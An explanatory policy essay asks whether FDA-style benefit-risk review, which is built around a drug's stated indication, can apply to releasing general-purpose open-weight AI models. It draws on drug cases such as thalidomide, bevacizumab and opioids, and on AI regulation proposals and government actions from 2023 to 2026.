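# Weighing benefit against risk without a defined use: drug review and open-weight AI models

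## Why a missing use is a problem for release decisions

Scientists, executives and politicians have suggested that powerful AI models should pass a review before release, as new drugs do. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence and approved the drug, and most other countries have an agency with similar powers. But a drug reviewer judges a product for a particular use, and the AI models that worry people most don't have one. This matters most when a developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download, because nobody can then limit what people do with it.

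### What a drug regulator decides

The FDA decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated disease in stated patients. The disease and patients together make up the drug's *indication*. The agency couldn't sort drugs into safe and unsafe without considering their use. Many chemotherapy drugs, for example, poison healthy cells along with cancerous ones, and no reviewer would approve them for headache. Regulators call this weighing of benefits against risks a *benefit-risk assessment*, and it depends on a *comparator*, meaning what patients would take or do if the drug were not available. If the agency approves the drug, the indication goes into the *label*, the official document that also sets out the dose, the warnings and the limits of use.

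Thalidomide shows how much a drug's approval can depend on its indication. An application to sell it in the United States reached the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey in 1960, when it was already on the market in dozens of countries as a sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness. According to the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Kelsey refused to approve it because the company had not supplied adequate evidence that it was safe. In the countries that did sell it, at least 10,000 children suffered severe physical defects. Yet in 2006 the FDA approved thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, under strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The drug's dangers were well known by then, but the FDA was weighing them against its benefits for a different disease and different patients.

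Any such answer depends on the regulator's power to make a firm test its product and its power to use the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call this combination "approval regulation" and treat it as the core of any regulation that can properly be called "FDA-style". Their definition excludes rules that only make firms report their test results, such as the one the White House set for large AI models in Executive Order 14110 in 2023. The two powers also reinforce each other, because a firm that needs approval has a reason to run more and better tests than it otherwise would, and to run them the way the regulator wants.

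Approval regulation works for drugs partly because reviewers know which harms to look for and in whom. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, a common harm that researchers have studied for decades and whose probability they can estimate and severity they can measure. They also point out that the size of the diseased population often limits how broadly risk has to be evaluated. Both advantages are easier to get when reviewers know who will take the drug and for what condition.

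### Weights, hosting and open release

An AI model of the kind discussed here is stored as a file of numbers, often billions of them, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful responses. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

With a *hosted model*, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests over the internet. The provider can refuse requests, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts, or withdraw the model. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the weights. People can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it, and they can modify it, for instance by training it further on their own examples. They can also share copies, so publication can't be reversed in practice. Javorsky contrasts this with drugs, which a company can recall.

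Most of the models in this debate are also *general-purpose*, meaning that nobody built them for one application. The same weights can translate a letter, write software, tutor a child in algebra, summarise a medical record or help draft a fraudulent email. A developer may describe some of these as the model's *intended use*, the legal term for the purpose for which a maker offers a product. That description can matter a good deal in law, but it doesn't change what the model can do on someone else's computer.

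A regulator can approve a drug for cancer and refuse it for headaches, but publishing a model's weights permits every use at once.

Drugs are also used outside their approved indications. In the United States, a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a disease that its label does not mention, and this *off-label use* is common. But a doctor still has to decide to prescribe the drug. Carpenter and Ezell observe that professional prescribers and the threat of lawsuits govern what happens to a drug after approval, and that the equivalent institutions for AI are at an early stage. They think the lack is especially marked when developers release weights openly, since the people who then use the model would probably have no compliance department, no reporting duties and no regulator who knows they exist. There is also no obvious counterpart to the insurer, who can decline to pay for a drug that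 doesn't help.

A second objection is that the question of use may not arise, because a new model often adds little to what people can already get. The objection is fair about how much a release adds. *Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools, and *marginal benefit* is the good it adds beyond what those models and tools already provide. If a dozen equally capable models are free to download, a thirteenth has little of either. But both terms specify only what a release is compared with (the comparator, in drug review), not what it is used for (the indication). A new model may add almost nothing for translators and a great deal for people who write malicious software, or the reverse.

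### The calls for drug-style approval

The best-known request for an FDA-style review of AI came at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked three witnesses which rules they would impose, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, first proposed a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment. He argued that somebody has to look at a product before a company introduces it to a hundred million people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted models to have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself.

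The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, was the only one who started from uses. She wanted rules for AI in particular contexts, strict for the riskiest and lighter for others. Kennedy asked whether Congress should first pass a law that allows some uses and forbids others, and Montgomery replied that Congress needed to define the highest-risk uses. Although she saw no need for a new agency, her approach is much closer to how drug law works than anything Marcus or Altman proposed. It is of limited help with open weights, however, because a rule about AI in elections binds the campaign that uses the model but doesn't help the developer decide whether to publish the weights.

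Marcus (2023) gave more detail a month later in *Replies to Senate Queries*, where he asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployments, with something analogous to clinical trials. The company would submit a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough), and outside experts would examine it and could demand more data. Small deployments for research would need little more than registration. He also suggested that the agency have separate directors for different forms of AI, such as chatbots and driverless cars, or for different risks, such as cybercrime and market manipulation.

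Marcus does not propose anything to take the place of a drug's indication. A clinical trial needs patients, an outcome to measure and a treatment to compare with. One can guess at all of these for a driverless car, but it is hard to know where to begin with a chatbot that a hundred million people will use for whatever they like. Marcus returned to the theme in 2024, when GeekWire reported him asking of any risky new form of AI, "Do the benefits to society really outweigh the costs?" That is the right question, but it covers every use and every person together. Drug regulators avoid having to answer such a broad question by asking about one disease at a time.

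Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, compared AI with drugs on a podcast on 6 October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a drug, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least as much scrutiny. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports his view that AI will not stop and is already too valuable in science, medicine and education to refuse. He wants developers to show that their systems are safe before release, instead of leaving society to discover the problems afterwards.

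Moving the burden of proof to developers would be a real change, and one can favour it without settling anything else. But a drug company only has to show that its drug is worth the risks for the indication it has chosen, which is in one respect a lighter burden than proving the drug safe. If a developer had to prove a general-purpose model safe without qualification, it would be held to a standard that no chemotherapy drug could meet.

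### The case against, and what governments did

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, made the same comparison. He said that officials were studying an order under which future models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary process. According to an analysis in Just Security, the order rejected an "FDA for AI" but still laid the groundwork for one, because it provided for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity.

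In practice, the government then went further than the text. At its request, OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called "the green light", which the Center for American Progress treats as de facto government approval. The White House also invoked export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut the models down.

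Against this background, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked drug-style approval in July 2026. It objects that industry will capture any agency with power over releases, that politicians will use the agency to punish companies they dislike, and that firms will never know where they stand. It considers the FDA's process deeply flawed and a poor model for such a fast-moving technology, but thinks the White House's improvised version may be worse. The FDA at least has to decide "on technical grounds tied to specific risks", whereas nobody outside the White House's process knew what had made the Fable model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

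The FDA can be specific largely because the applicant has named a disease. Without a named disease, even a conscientious regulator could end up with standards nearly as vague as the ones Cato criticizes. GPT-5.6 and Fable are hosted models, so the government could ask for a slower launch, and Anthropic could withdraw Fable and bring it back with new guardrails. If the weights had been published, there would have been only one release decision, with no chance to reverse it.

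*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under consideration in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug review in one respect, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. As described there, the bills would judge models by their danger. Drug reviewers also weigh benefit, since they would approve very few drugs if they considered only danger.

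### What would have to replace the indication

Carpenter and Ezell complain that comparisons between drug review and AI regulation have so far relied on "vague metaphors", and they doubt that regulators can define the product they would be regulating. A molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, so data from thousands of patients are evidence about the same product. AI models keep changing as people train them further or connect them to other software, and each change can alter the risks. Carpenter and Ezell present this as a difficulty to work on and say explicitly that it does not prove approval is impossible.

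The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contains the fullest statement of the problem of use. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, where someone can check whether a product works and is safe for its purpose. For the underlying general-purpose model, it sees "potentially intractable challenges", mainly that nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. It also thinks the debate has focused on safety and neglected the other half of the FDA's job, judging whether the product does any good. Javorsky, who favours an FDA for AI, similarly complains that developers' promises to cure cancer and end poverty are "notably light on specifics".

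Reviewing only the applications, and not the model itself, might be enough for a hosted model, since the provider can still control access behind the applications. With an open-weight model, the developer has to decide whether to publish before the applications exist, and people it has never met will build them. Javorsky concedes that openly available systems would be nearly impossible to regulate, but calls this something of a red herring because only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced models. The small number of companies makes it easy to find the people to question before a release, but it doesn't help afterwards and doesn't settle what to ask them.

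The first of two questions is whether anything can do for a model what the indication does for a drug. A substitute would have to narrow the review enough for someone to finish it, by specifying whose benefits and which harms count and what to compare them with. Ideally, it would also still apply after approval, as a drug's label does to some extent, so that the model people use bears some relation to the one reviewers judged.

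The second question is whether it would be wise to imitate the drug regulator, even if it were possible. Suppose reviewers listed ten uses of a model and gave a separate verdict on each, a *use-by-use judgment*, favouring nine and opposing the tenth. A drug regulator could approve the nine and refuse the tenth, but a developer publishing weights can only release them for all ten uses or for none. The decision therefore calls for a *whole-product judgment*, one verdict across all the uses together, and it is unclear whether the ten separate verdicts would help or mislead anyone trying to reach it.

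## How an indication settles a drug's benefit-risk judgment

Under US law, before a company can sell a new drug, the FDA must determine that it is safe and effective under the conditions of use described in its label. According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a company shows effectiveness by producing substantial evidence that the drug has the effect the company claims. Since all drugs can have adverse effects, the agency treats a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks.

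Effectiveness depends on a stated use as much as safety does, because nobody can show that a drug works without saying what it is supposed to do. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to weigh benefits against risks in a structured way, but specified that this did not change the criteria for approval. In response, the FDA created a one-page table, the Benefit-Risk Framework, which its reviewers now complete for every new drug.

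### The framework, row by row

The table has four rows of analysis and a final row for the overall conclusion. In each analysis row, reviewers enter the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the next.

The top row, *analysis of condition*, covers the disease and the patients the company proposes to treat. Reviewers describe how common the disease is, how long it lasts, how it progresses, how often it kills or disables, and which symptoms matter most to patients. They also note whether some groups fare worse and how the disease affects public health. None of this concerns the drug, so a reviewer could fill in most of the row before the drug existed.

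Reviewers next consider *current treatment options*. They look at how well the approved treatments and the usual standard of care work, what side effects they have, and which patients do not respond to them or cannot tolerate them. Because reviewers also consider off-label drugs and treatments that aren't drugs, they compare the new drug with the treatments doctors actually use, not only the ones the FDA has approved.

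The *benefit* row is the first about the drug itself. Reviewers judge the design of the clinical trials and whether the *endpoints*, the outcomes measured, matter to patients or at least predict something that does. They record the size of the effect, how precisely the trials measured it and how long it lasts. They also look at how the effect varies among patients, because a modest average can hide a few who live much longer. They consider whether the results will hold for the people likely to take the drug, who may be older and sicker than those in the trials.

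Under *risk and risk management*, reviewers list the harms, with their severity, frequency and reversibility, and consider how confident they can be that the drug caused them. They ask whether doctors could predict a harm or catch it early. They also consider that patients may be monitored less closely once the drug is on the market, and that people may misuse it or be exposed to it by accident. They then consider what the agency could do about these risks. It can add warnings to the label, require more studies, or impose a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a set of special safety requirements for a drug with serious risks.

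Natalizumab (Tysabri), a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows why risk and risk management share a row. Jim Smith, director of the FDA's Office of New Drug Policy, describes the case in the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast*. A few months after approval, two patients developed a life-threatening brain infection that had not appeared in the trials, and the company withdrew the drug. The FDA reviewed the evidence again and decided the benefits still outweighed the risks for this progressively disabling disease. It let the drug return on condition that doctors regularly evaluate their patients and that the company study the infections further.

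In the last row, reviewers bring the evidence together and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They consider timing, since a harm may appear within weeks while a benefit may take years. They ask whether the patients who suffer the harms are also the ones who benefit. It helps if patients can tell early whether a drug is working, because those it doesn't help can stop taking it.

### What the disease, the patients and the alternatives each do

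The disease determines how much harm is tolerable. The FDA accepts more risk for a serious disease with no good treatment, and less risk when patients have many safer options or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent illness. Smith's example of low tolerance is a drug for large numbers of otherwise healthy people whose mild symptoms would go away without it.

The indication also affects how much uncertainty the agency will accept. When a serious disease is rare, the agency may accept smaller trials, because there aren't enough patients for large ones. It may also grant *accelerated approval*, which lets a company start selling a drug for a serious disease on promising but indirect evidence while it runs trials to confirm the benefit. The agency would probably accept less doubt about a drug for a minor complaint that doctors can already treat. But even a drug for a very serious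 disease needs substantial evidence that it works.

The disease also determines which outcomes reviewers count. For a cancer that kills within two years, they want to know whether patients live longer or feel better. A drug for lupus or itching needs different measurements.

The patient population determines who is exposed to the drug and over whom the reviewers average its effects. So the FDA may refuse a drug that some patients would willingly take, if it expects more harm than good across the whole group and nobody can tell beforehand who will benefit. If doctors can identify the patients who will benefit, for instance by age, severity or a genetic marker, the company can ask for a narrower indication and may well get it. For some drugs, such as opioids, the agency also counts misuse and overdose among people other than the intended patients.

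Reviewers compare a drug with the alternative treatments for the same indication. A drug with serious risks may still be worth approving if it helps people who do not respond to existing treatments, but the same results would be unimpressive if a safer drug already helped them. When the comparison is critical, the FDA suggests testing the new drug directly against an approved one.

### From a table of effects to a weighted sum

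Assessors for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, condense the evidence further by putting the main results into an *effects table*. The current template for the EMA's *CHMP assessment report* limits the table to fewer than ten effects, and preferably fewer than seven. Good effects are listed above bad ones, in order of importance. Each row gives the result with the drug, the result in the control group and a note on the strength of the evidence.

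The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012), which developed the table, includes a trial version for vandetanib, a drug for inoperable thyroid cancer. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 30.5 months with the drug and 19.3 months with placebo. Severe diarrhoea affected 10.8% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on placebo, and a serious disturbance in the heart's electrical cycle affected 13.4% on the drug and 1.0% on placebo. These few rows show what patients stand to gain and what they risk, but not how many months without progression would justify the added risk of a heart problem. Assessors have to make that judgment and defend it in a separate section of the template.

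*Multi-criteria decision analysis* is a way to make the same judgment with numbers. Assessors give each outcome a weight that represents its importance, and then add up the differences between the drug and the comparator:

net benefit = sum over outcomes of weight × (effect with the drug − effect with the comparator), averaged over the indicated population

Assessors give harms negative weights or score them on a scale where fewer is better. Since months of survival and percentages of patients with diarrhoea are in different units, the usual method first converts every result to a scale from 0, the worst plausible value, to 1, the best. *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov, 2021) gives the conversion as (result − worst) ÷ (best − worst). Assessors choose the weights by comparing the value of moving across each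 full scale. For example, they judge whether going from worst to best on survival is worth more than going from worst to best on diarrhoea, and by how much. Statisticians can also allow for uncertainty in the trial results and calculate the probability that the drug scores higher than its comparator.

Every term in the formula comes from the indication or from existing treatments for it. The disease determines which outcomes to include and largely determines their weights. The average is taken over patients with the disease, and the figure to subtract comes from the treatments they already have. Anyone applying the formula to a general-purpose AI model has to find all these terms somewhere else.

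A weighted sum has a known flaw even for drugs. Menzies and colleagues explain that good safety can make up for poor efficacy without limit, so the method can favour a drug that does almost nothing or one that is extremely dangerous. Suppose benefit and safety have equal weight. A perfectly safe sugar pill scores 0 for benefit and 1 for safety, for a total of 0.5, and ties with a drug that scores 0.5 on each. One remedy is to multiply the scores, which gives the sugar pill zero. In simulations of many scenarios, Menzies and colleagues found that multiplication and another method that penalizes extreme values usually led to more intuitive recommendations than the weighted sum.

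The FDA calls its framework a "structured, qualitative approach", and Smith says there is "no set formula" because every case is different. The agency considers a company's calculations but does not let them determine its decision. An EMA working group likewise recommended a mainly qualitative method. The later EMA project was more favourable to quantitative methods. Its staff built models with the assessors of five drugs then under review, each in less than a working day, and the assessors rated the exercise above their usual process on all twenty questions they answered. Even so, the project recommended full models mainly for difficult or contentious drugs. Regulators rarely calculate the weighted sum, so it is best read as a way of making their reasoning explicit.

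### One side effect, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much the indication can matter. Suppose a drug causes serious liver injury in 2 of every 100 people who take it, whatever they take it for, and reviewers score each death as 100 points and each liver injury as 30.

With the first disease, 40 of 100 patients die within a year under standard care, and 30 die with the drug. The drug prevents 10 deaths, which add 1,000 points, and causes 2 liver injuries, which subtract 60. Its net benefit is 940 points per 100 patients.

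The second disease is an itchy rash that clears up in two weeks without treatment. The drug spares 60 of 100 patients one week of itching, and the reviewers value each of those weeks at half a point. The benefit is therefore 30 points and the harm is still 60, so the drug fails by 30 points.

Small changes in the weights wouldn't reverse these verdicts. Reviewers would reverse the first only if they considered a liver injury more than five times as bad as a death. Halving the weight of a liver injury, or doubling the value of a week without itching, would only bring the second to a tie.

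The other parts of the indication matter too. If a second drug for the lethal disease prevents just as many deaths without injuring the liver, the first drug has no extra benefit to justify its injuries. Suppose also that one in ten patients with the rash has a severe form that itches for months, so that relief is worth 5 points instead of half a point. The drug is then clearly worthwhile for those patients, but its harm still slightly outweighs its benefit across all patients with the rash.

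| Patients (all figures invented) | Comparator | Benefit per 100 patients | Harm per 100 patients | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal disease | Standard care | 1,000 | 60 | +940 |
| Lethal disease | Equally effective drug without liver injury | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Mild rash | No treatment | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| Severe rash | No treatment | 300 | 60 | +240 |
| All rash patients, one in ten severe | No treatment | 57 | 60 | −3 |

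A regulator faced with these results would approve the drug for severe rash and refuse it for rash in general.

### Bevacizumab and breast cancer

Real cases are messier, mainly because reviewers disagree about how to weigh benefits against risks and trial results differ. Both problems arose in the FDA's dispute with the company Genentech over bevacizumab (Avastin), an antibody that slows the growth of blood vessels into tumours. The FDA first approved it in 2004 for colorectal cancer that had spread, and later for certain lung, kidney and brain cancers.

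In February 2008 the agency added a breast cancer indication for bevacizumab under accelerated approval. It covered women with HER2-negative breast cancer that had metastasised, or spread to other parts of the body, and who had not yet had chemotherapy for the metastatic disease. They were to take bevacizumab with paclitaxel, a standard chemotherapy drug. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) describes the disease as essentially incurable, with a median survival of 18 to 24 months. Treatment aims to relieve symptoms and prolong life without making the remaining time worse.

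The approval relied on a single trial, E2100, in which researchers randomly assigned 722 women to paclitaxel alone or paclitaxel with bevacizumab. The main endpoint was *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Bevacizumab lengthened the median by 5.5 months and roughly halved the risk of progression or death at any given time (a *hazard ratio* of 0.48), but the women who received it did not live significantly longer.

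E2100 had other weaknesses. Doctors and patients knew who was receiving bevacizumab, which could have influenced their judgment of whether a tumour had grown. The FDA therefore required a second reading of the scans and records by reviewers who did not know. These reviewers confirmed the delay in progression. However, *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) reports that data were incomplete for 10% of patients and that researchers had lost track of another 34%. An earlier trial, AVF2119g, had found no benefit in women who had already had several treatments. In December 2007 the FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval. The agency approved the drug anyway because the delay in progression was so large, on condition that two further trials confirm it.

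The further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, compared bevacizumab with a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. All the women also received chemotherapy, though not the paclitaxel used in E2100. The table gives the results the FDA considered, as Vitry and colleagues list them. A hazard ratio below 1 favours bevacizumab.

| Trial | Patients | Chemotherapy in both groups | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death |
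|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | 722 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| AVADO | 736 | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| RIBBON-1, first cohort | 622 | A taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| RIBBON-1, second cohort | 615 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| AVF2119g (previously treated patients) | 462 | Capecitabine | 0.7 months | 0.98 | 1.05 |

None of the differences in overall survival was statistically significant. Bevacizumab did delay progression in AVADO and RIBBON-1, but by far fewer months than in E2100. The hazard ratios look less disappointing, with a reduction of 31 to 38% in the rate of progression or death. Published analyses differ slightly from the FDA's. In *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer*, Rossari, Metzger-Filho and colleagues (2012) give medians for AVADO that are 1.9 months apart. They pooled the three trials of first treatment,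 with 2,695 patients, and found a hazard ratio of 0.70 for progression or death and 0.95 for death, which is compatible with no effect on survival.

Genentech argued that bevacizumab might work especially well with paclitaxel, which would explain why E2100 had the best result. Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, found no clinical or laboratory evidence for this. He suggested that E2100 might have produced a "random high" because the researchers stopped it early, after 65% of the planned events, when estimates are less stable. Results from MERiDiAN, a later trial of the same combination, support him. The review *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* reports a median of 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 without, a gain of 2.2 months, which is less than half the gain in E2100.

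A better argument for the drug was that many women in the comparison groups eventually received it too, which Rossari and colleagues point out could hide an effect on survival. About 40% of the patients in AVADO and 60% in RIBBON-1 received bevacizumab after their cancer had progressed. Rossari and colleagues also cite a separate analysis of individual patients' data from the three trials, in which 82% of women on bevacizumab were alive after a year, against 77% of the others. But E2100 did not allow women to switch, and it also found no significant gain in overall survival, so switching alone is unlikely to explain the missing benefit.

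The harms were clearer. In the pooled trials of first treatment, 37% of women on bevacizumab had a severe, life-threatening or fatal side effect, compared with 23% of those on chemotherapy alone. These side effects included dangerously high blood pressure, bleeding, blood clots and holes in the stomach or bowel. Pazdur also attributed the deaths of 0.8 to 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials to the drug. But Vitry and colleagues report that treatment-related deaths were about equally common with and without bevacizumab, which weakens that figure as evidence of harm.

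Pazdur's case for withdrawal in December 2010 drew on every part of the indication. Since 1999, the FDA had recommended that trials in women starting treatment for metastatic breast cancer show longer survival. It regarded progression-free survival as an indirect sign of benefit, which counted only if the improvement was large. Most progression in these trials was a change on a scan, and the women had few or no symptoms when they enrolled, so there was little evidence that bevacizumab made them feel better. The FDA had approved trastuzumab with chemotherapy for HER2-positive tumours in 1998 and gemcitabine with paclitaxel in 2004, both as first treatments for metastatic breast cancer and both on evidence that patients lived longer.

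Many patients disagreed. Vitry and colleagues report that about 17,000 women with advanced breast cancer were taking bevacizumab at the time. When Genentech contested the withdrawal at a public hearing in June 2011, several survivors, who called themselves "super-responders", testified that they owed their lives to the drug. One member of a survivors' group reminded the panel of women who could not testify, including one who had suffered a brain haemorrhage. The FDA acknowledged that some patients might benefit, but nobody had found a way to identify them. The agency explained in *Questions and Answers about Avastin* (2010) that it decides for the population of patients with a disease, while doctors and patients decide on individual treatment, and that the drug's cost played no part in its decision.

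The advisers at the hearing voted unanimously against Avastin's breast cancer indication, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked it on 18 November 2011. Karst (2011), in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*, calls this the first such withdrawal to go through the full hearing procedure. Hamburg withdrew the indication instead of restricting it because Genentech had not identified any group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim*. Doctors could still prescribe the drug for breast cancer off-label.

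Bevacizumab remained approved for certain colon, lung, kidney and brain cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision*. It had not proved safer in those diseases. Rossari and colleagues cite research across several cancers in which bevacizumab roughly doubled the risk of a hole in the stomach or bowel. The increase was statistically significant only among patients with colorectal cancer, one of the indications the FDA left in place. A drug's risks can thus differ between diseases, and an indication can be worth keeping even if it has the clearest evidence of a particular danger.

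Regulators in several other countries kept bevacizumab's breast cancer indication. A committee of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an association of US cancer centres, voted 24 to 0 to keep recommending the drug with paclitaxel in the network's treatment guidelines. Vitry and colleagues note that nine of the 27 members of the network's breast cancer panel had received financial support from Genentech, but money is unlikely to explain all the disagreement. In an international survey of 564 participants, mostly cancer doctors, 52% agreed with withdrawing the indication because the later trials had shown smaller benefits, and 48% did not think this was a valid reason.

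All these people were considering the same drug, the same disease and largely the same trials, but they disagreed about how much a few months without tumour growth are worth if patients don't live longer. Companies wanted the FDA to say how many months would be enough. Hamburg declined to set a "bright-line" cutoff, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Decision Leaves Lingering Uncertainty As To Threshold Level Of Progression-Free Survival*.

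## What happens when drugs are used outside their indication

A drug's indication determines what its maker must prove and may advertise, but it doesn't limit what doctors may prescribe. American doctors could therefore keep prescribing bevacizumab for breast cancer. According to *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*, the Supreme Court has called off-label prescribing "an accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating drugs without interfering in the practice of medicine.

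Doctors often have good reasons to prescribe drugs off-label. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* gives two: children and pregnant women may have no labelled treatment because researchers have historically kept them out of clinical trials, and other patients have already tried the labelled treatments without success. Sometimes the label also lags behind the evidence. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin to prevent heart attacks well before the FDA approved it for that purpose.

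The FDA has not weighed the benefits and risks of a typical off-label use. If many patients take drugs off-label, their safety must depend partly on something other than the indication.

### How common off-label use is

A much-cited estimate comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006), which used nationally representative data from 2001 on the drugs American doctors prescribed in their offices and the diagnoses they prescribed them for. The sample covered the 100 most-used drugs and 60 other common ones chosen at random, according to Dartmouth Medical School (2006). The researchers classed each pairing of drug and diagnosis as FDA-approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support.

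About 21% of all use in the sample was off-label, or some 150 million uses in the year. Of that off-label use, 73% had little or no scientific support, so roughly 15% of all use was both off-label and poorly supported. The off-label share was much higher for some drugs, including gabapentin (83%), an epilepsy drug that doctors often prescribe for pain, and the antidepressant amitriptyline (81%). Some specialties also rely heavily on off-label use. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates of 50 to 75% for cancer therapies, and a study in which 62% of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription.

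A newer estimate is somewhat higher. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 Americans reported in a national survey between 2016 and 2021. Under their narrow definition, a prescription is on-label only if the label covers the condition the patient took the drug for. Under their broad definition, it is on-label if the label covers at least one of the patient's conditions. Someone with epilepsy who takes gabapentin for back pain is therefore off-label under the narrow definition and on-label under the broad one. The off-label share was 44% under the narrow definition and 25% under the broad one.

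Blankart and Lichtenberg also checked for *contraindications*, conditions in which the label warns that a drug's risks outweigh any possible benefit. They found that 54% of prescriptions went to patients with at least one such condition. This figure is surprisingly high, and the method may inflate it, since the study matched drugs to fairly coarse disease categories and relied on patients' own reports of their conditions. Contraindications were slightly more common among on-label prescriptions (56%) than off-label ones (49%). A patient can have the disease on the label and still differ from the patients for whom the FDA judged the drug worthwhile.

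### Whether off-label use does more harm

Off-label use is hard to study because doctors usually don't have to record why they prescribe a drug. The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* describes an exception in Quebec, where doctors using an electronic record system had to enter the reason for every new prescription, the reason for stopping or changing it, and any adverse event.

Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues used these records in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016) to follow 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions from 2005 to 2009. They tracked each prescription until the treatment or the follow-up period ended. Nearly 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong scientific evidence, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

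Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, compared with 12.5 for on-label use, or about seven more for every 10,000 people taking a drug for a month. After adjusting for differences between patients and drugs, the researchers estimated that the rate was 44% higher for off-label use.

The increase came mainly from the poorly supported uses. The table gives hazard ratios relative to on-label use, where 1 means the same rate of adverse events.

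| Type of use | Adjusted hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All off-label use | 1.44 | 1.30–1.60 |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 1.54 | 1.37–1.72 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 1.10 | 0.88–1.38 |

Eguale and colleagues concluded that well-supported off-label use had the same risk as on-label use. That conclusion is a little too strong, because this group included only about 3,400 prescriptions and the confidence interval includes a risk up to 38% higher. They also didn't assign patients to treatments at random. Doctors may turn to unproven uses for patients who are already harder to treat, and statistical adjustment can't be counted on to remove all of that difference. The researchers counted only harms, so the study can't show whether the off-label prescriptions were worth their risks.

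Even so, the pattern makes sense. A label is useful largely because it records that somebody has tested a drug for a particular purpose. If researchers have tested the drug just as well for another purpose, it may not matter much to the patient that the label omits it. Whether anyone has studied the use at all seems to matter more.

### Opioids and people who are not the patient

Off-label use still involves a doctor and a patient, but many of the people harmed by opioid painkillers had never been prescribed them. Some took relatives' leftover pills, and others bought lawfully prescribed pills on the illegal market.

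In 2016 the FDA asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how it should take such harms into account. Their *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017) reports that annual overdose deaths from prescription opioids tripled between 1999 and 2011. By 2015, about 2 million Americans aged 12 or over had an opioid use disorder involving prescription drugs. Most people prescribed opioids did not misuse them, but a majority of heroin users said their misuse or addiction had begun with prescription opioids.

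The National Academies' committee thought the FDA's usual approach, which weighs the evidence a company submits about its own product, works well for most drugs but not for opioids. It recommended that the agency ask whether the benefits of opioids "as actually used" outweigh the harms. That would mean considering off-label use, patients' families, crime and unemployment, diversion, and the effect on the market for illegal drugs.

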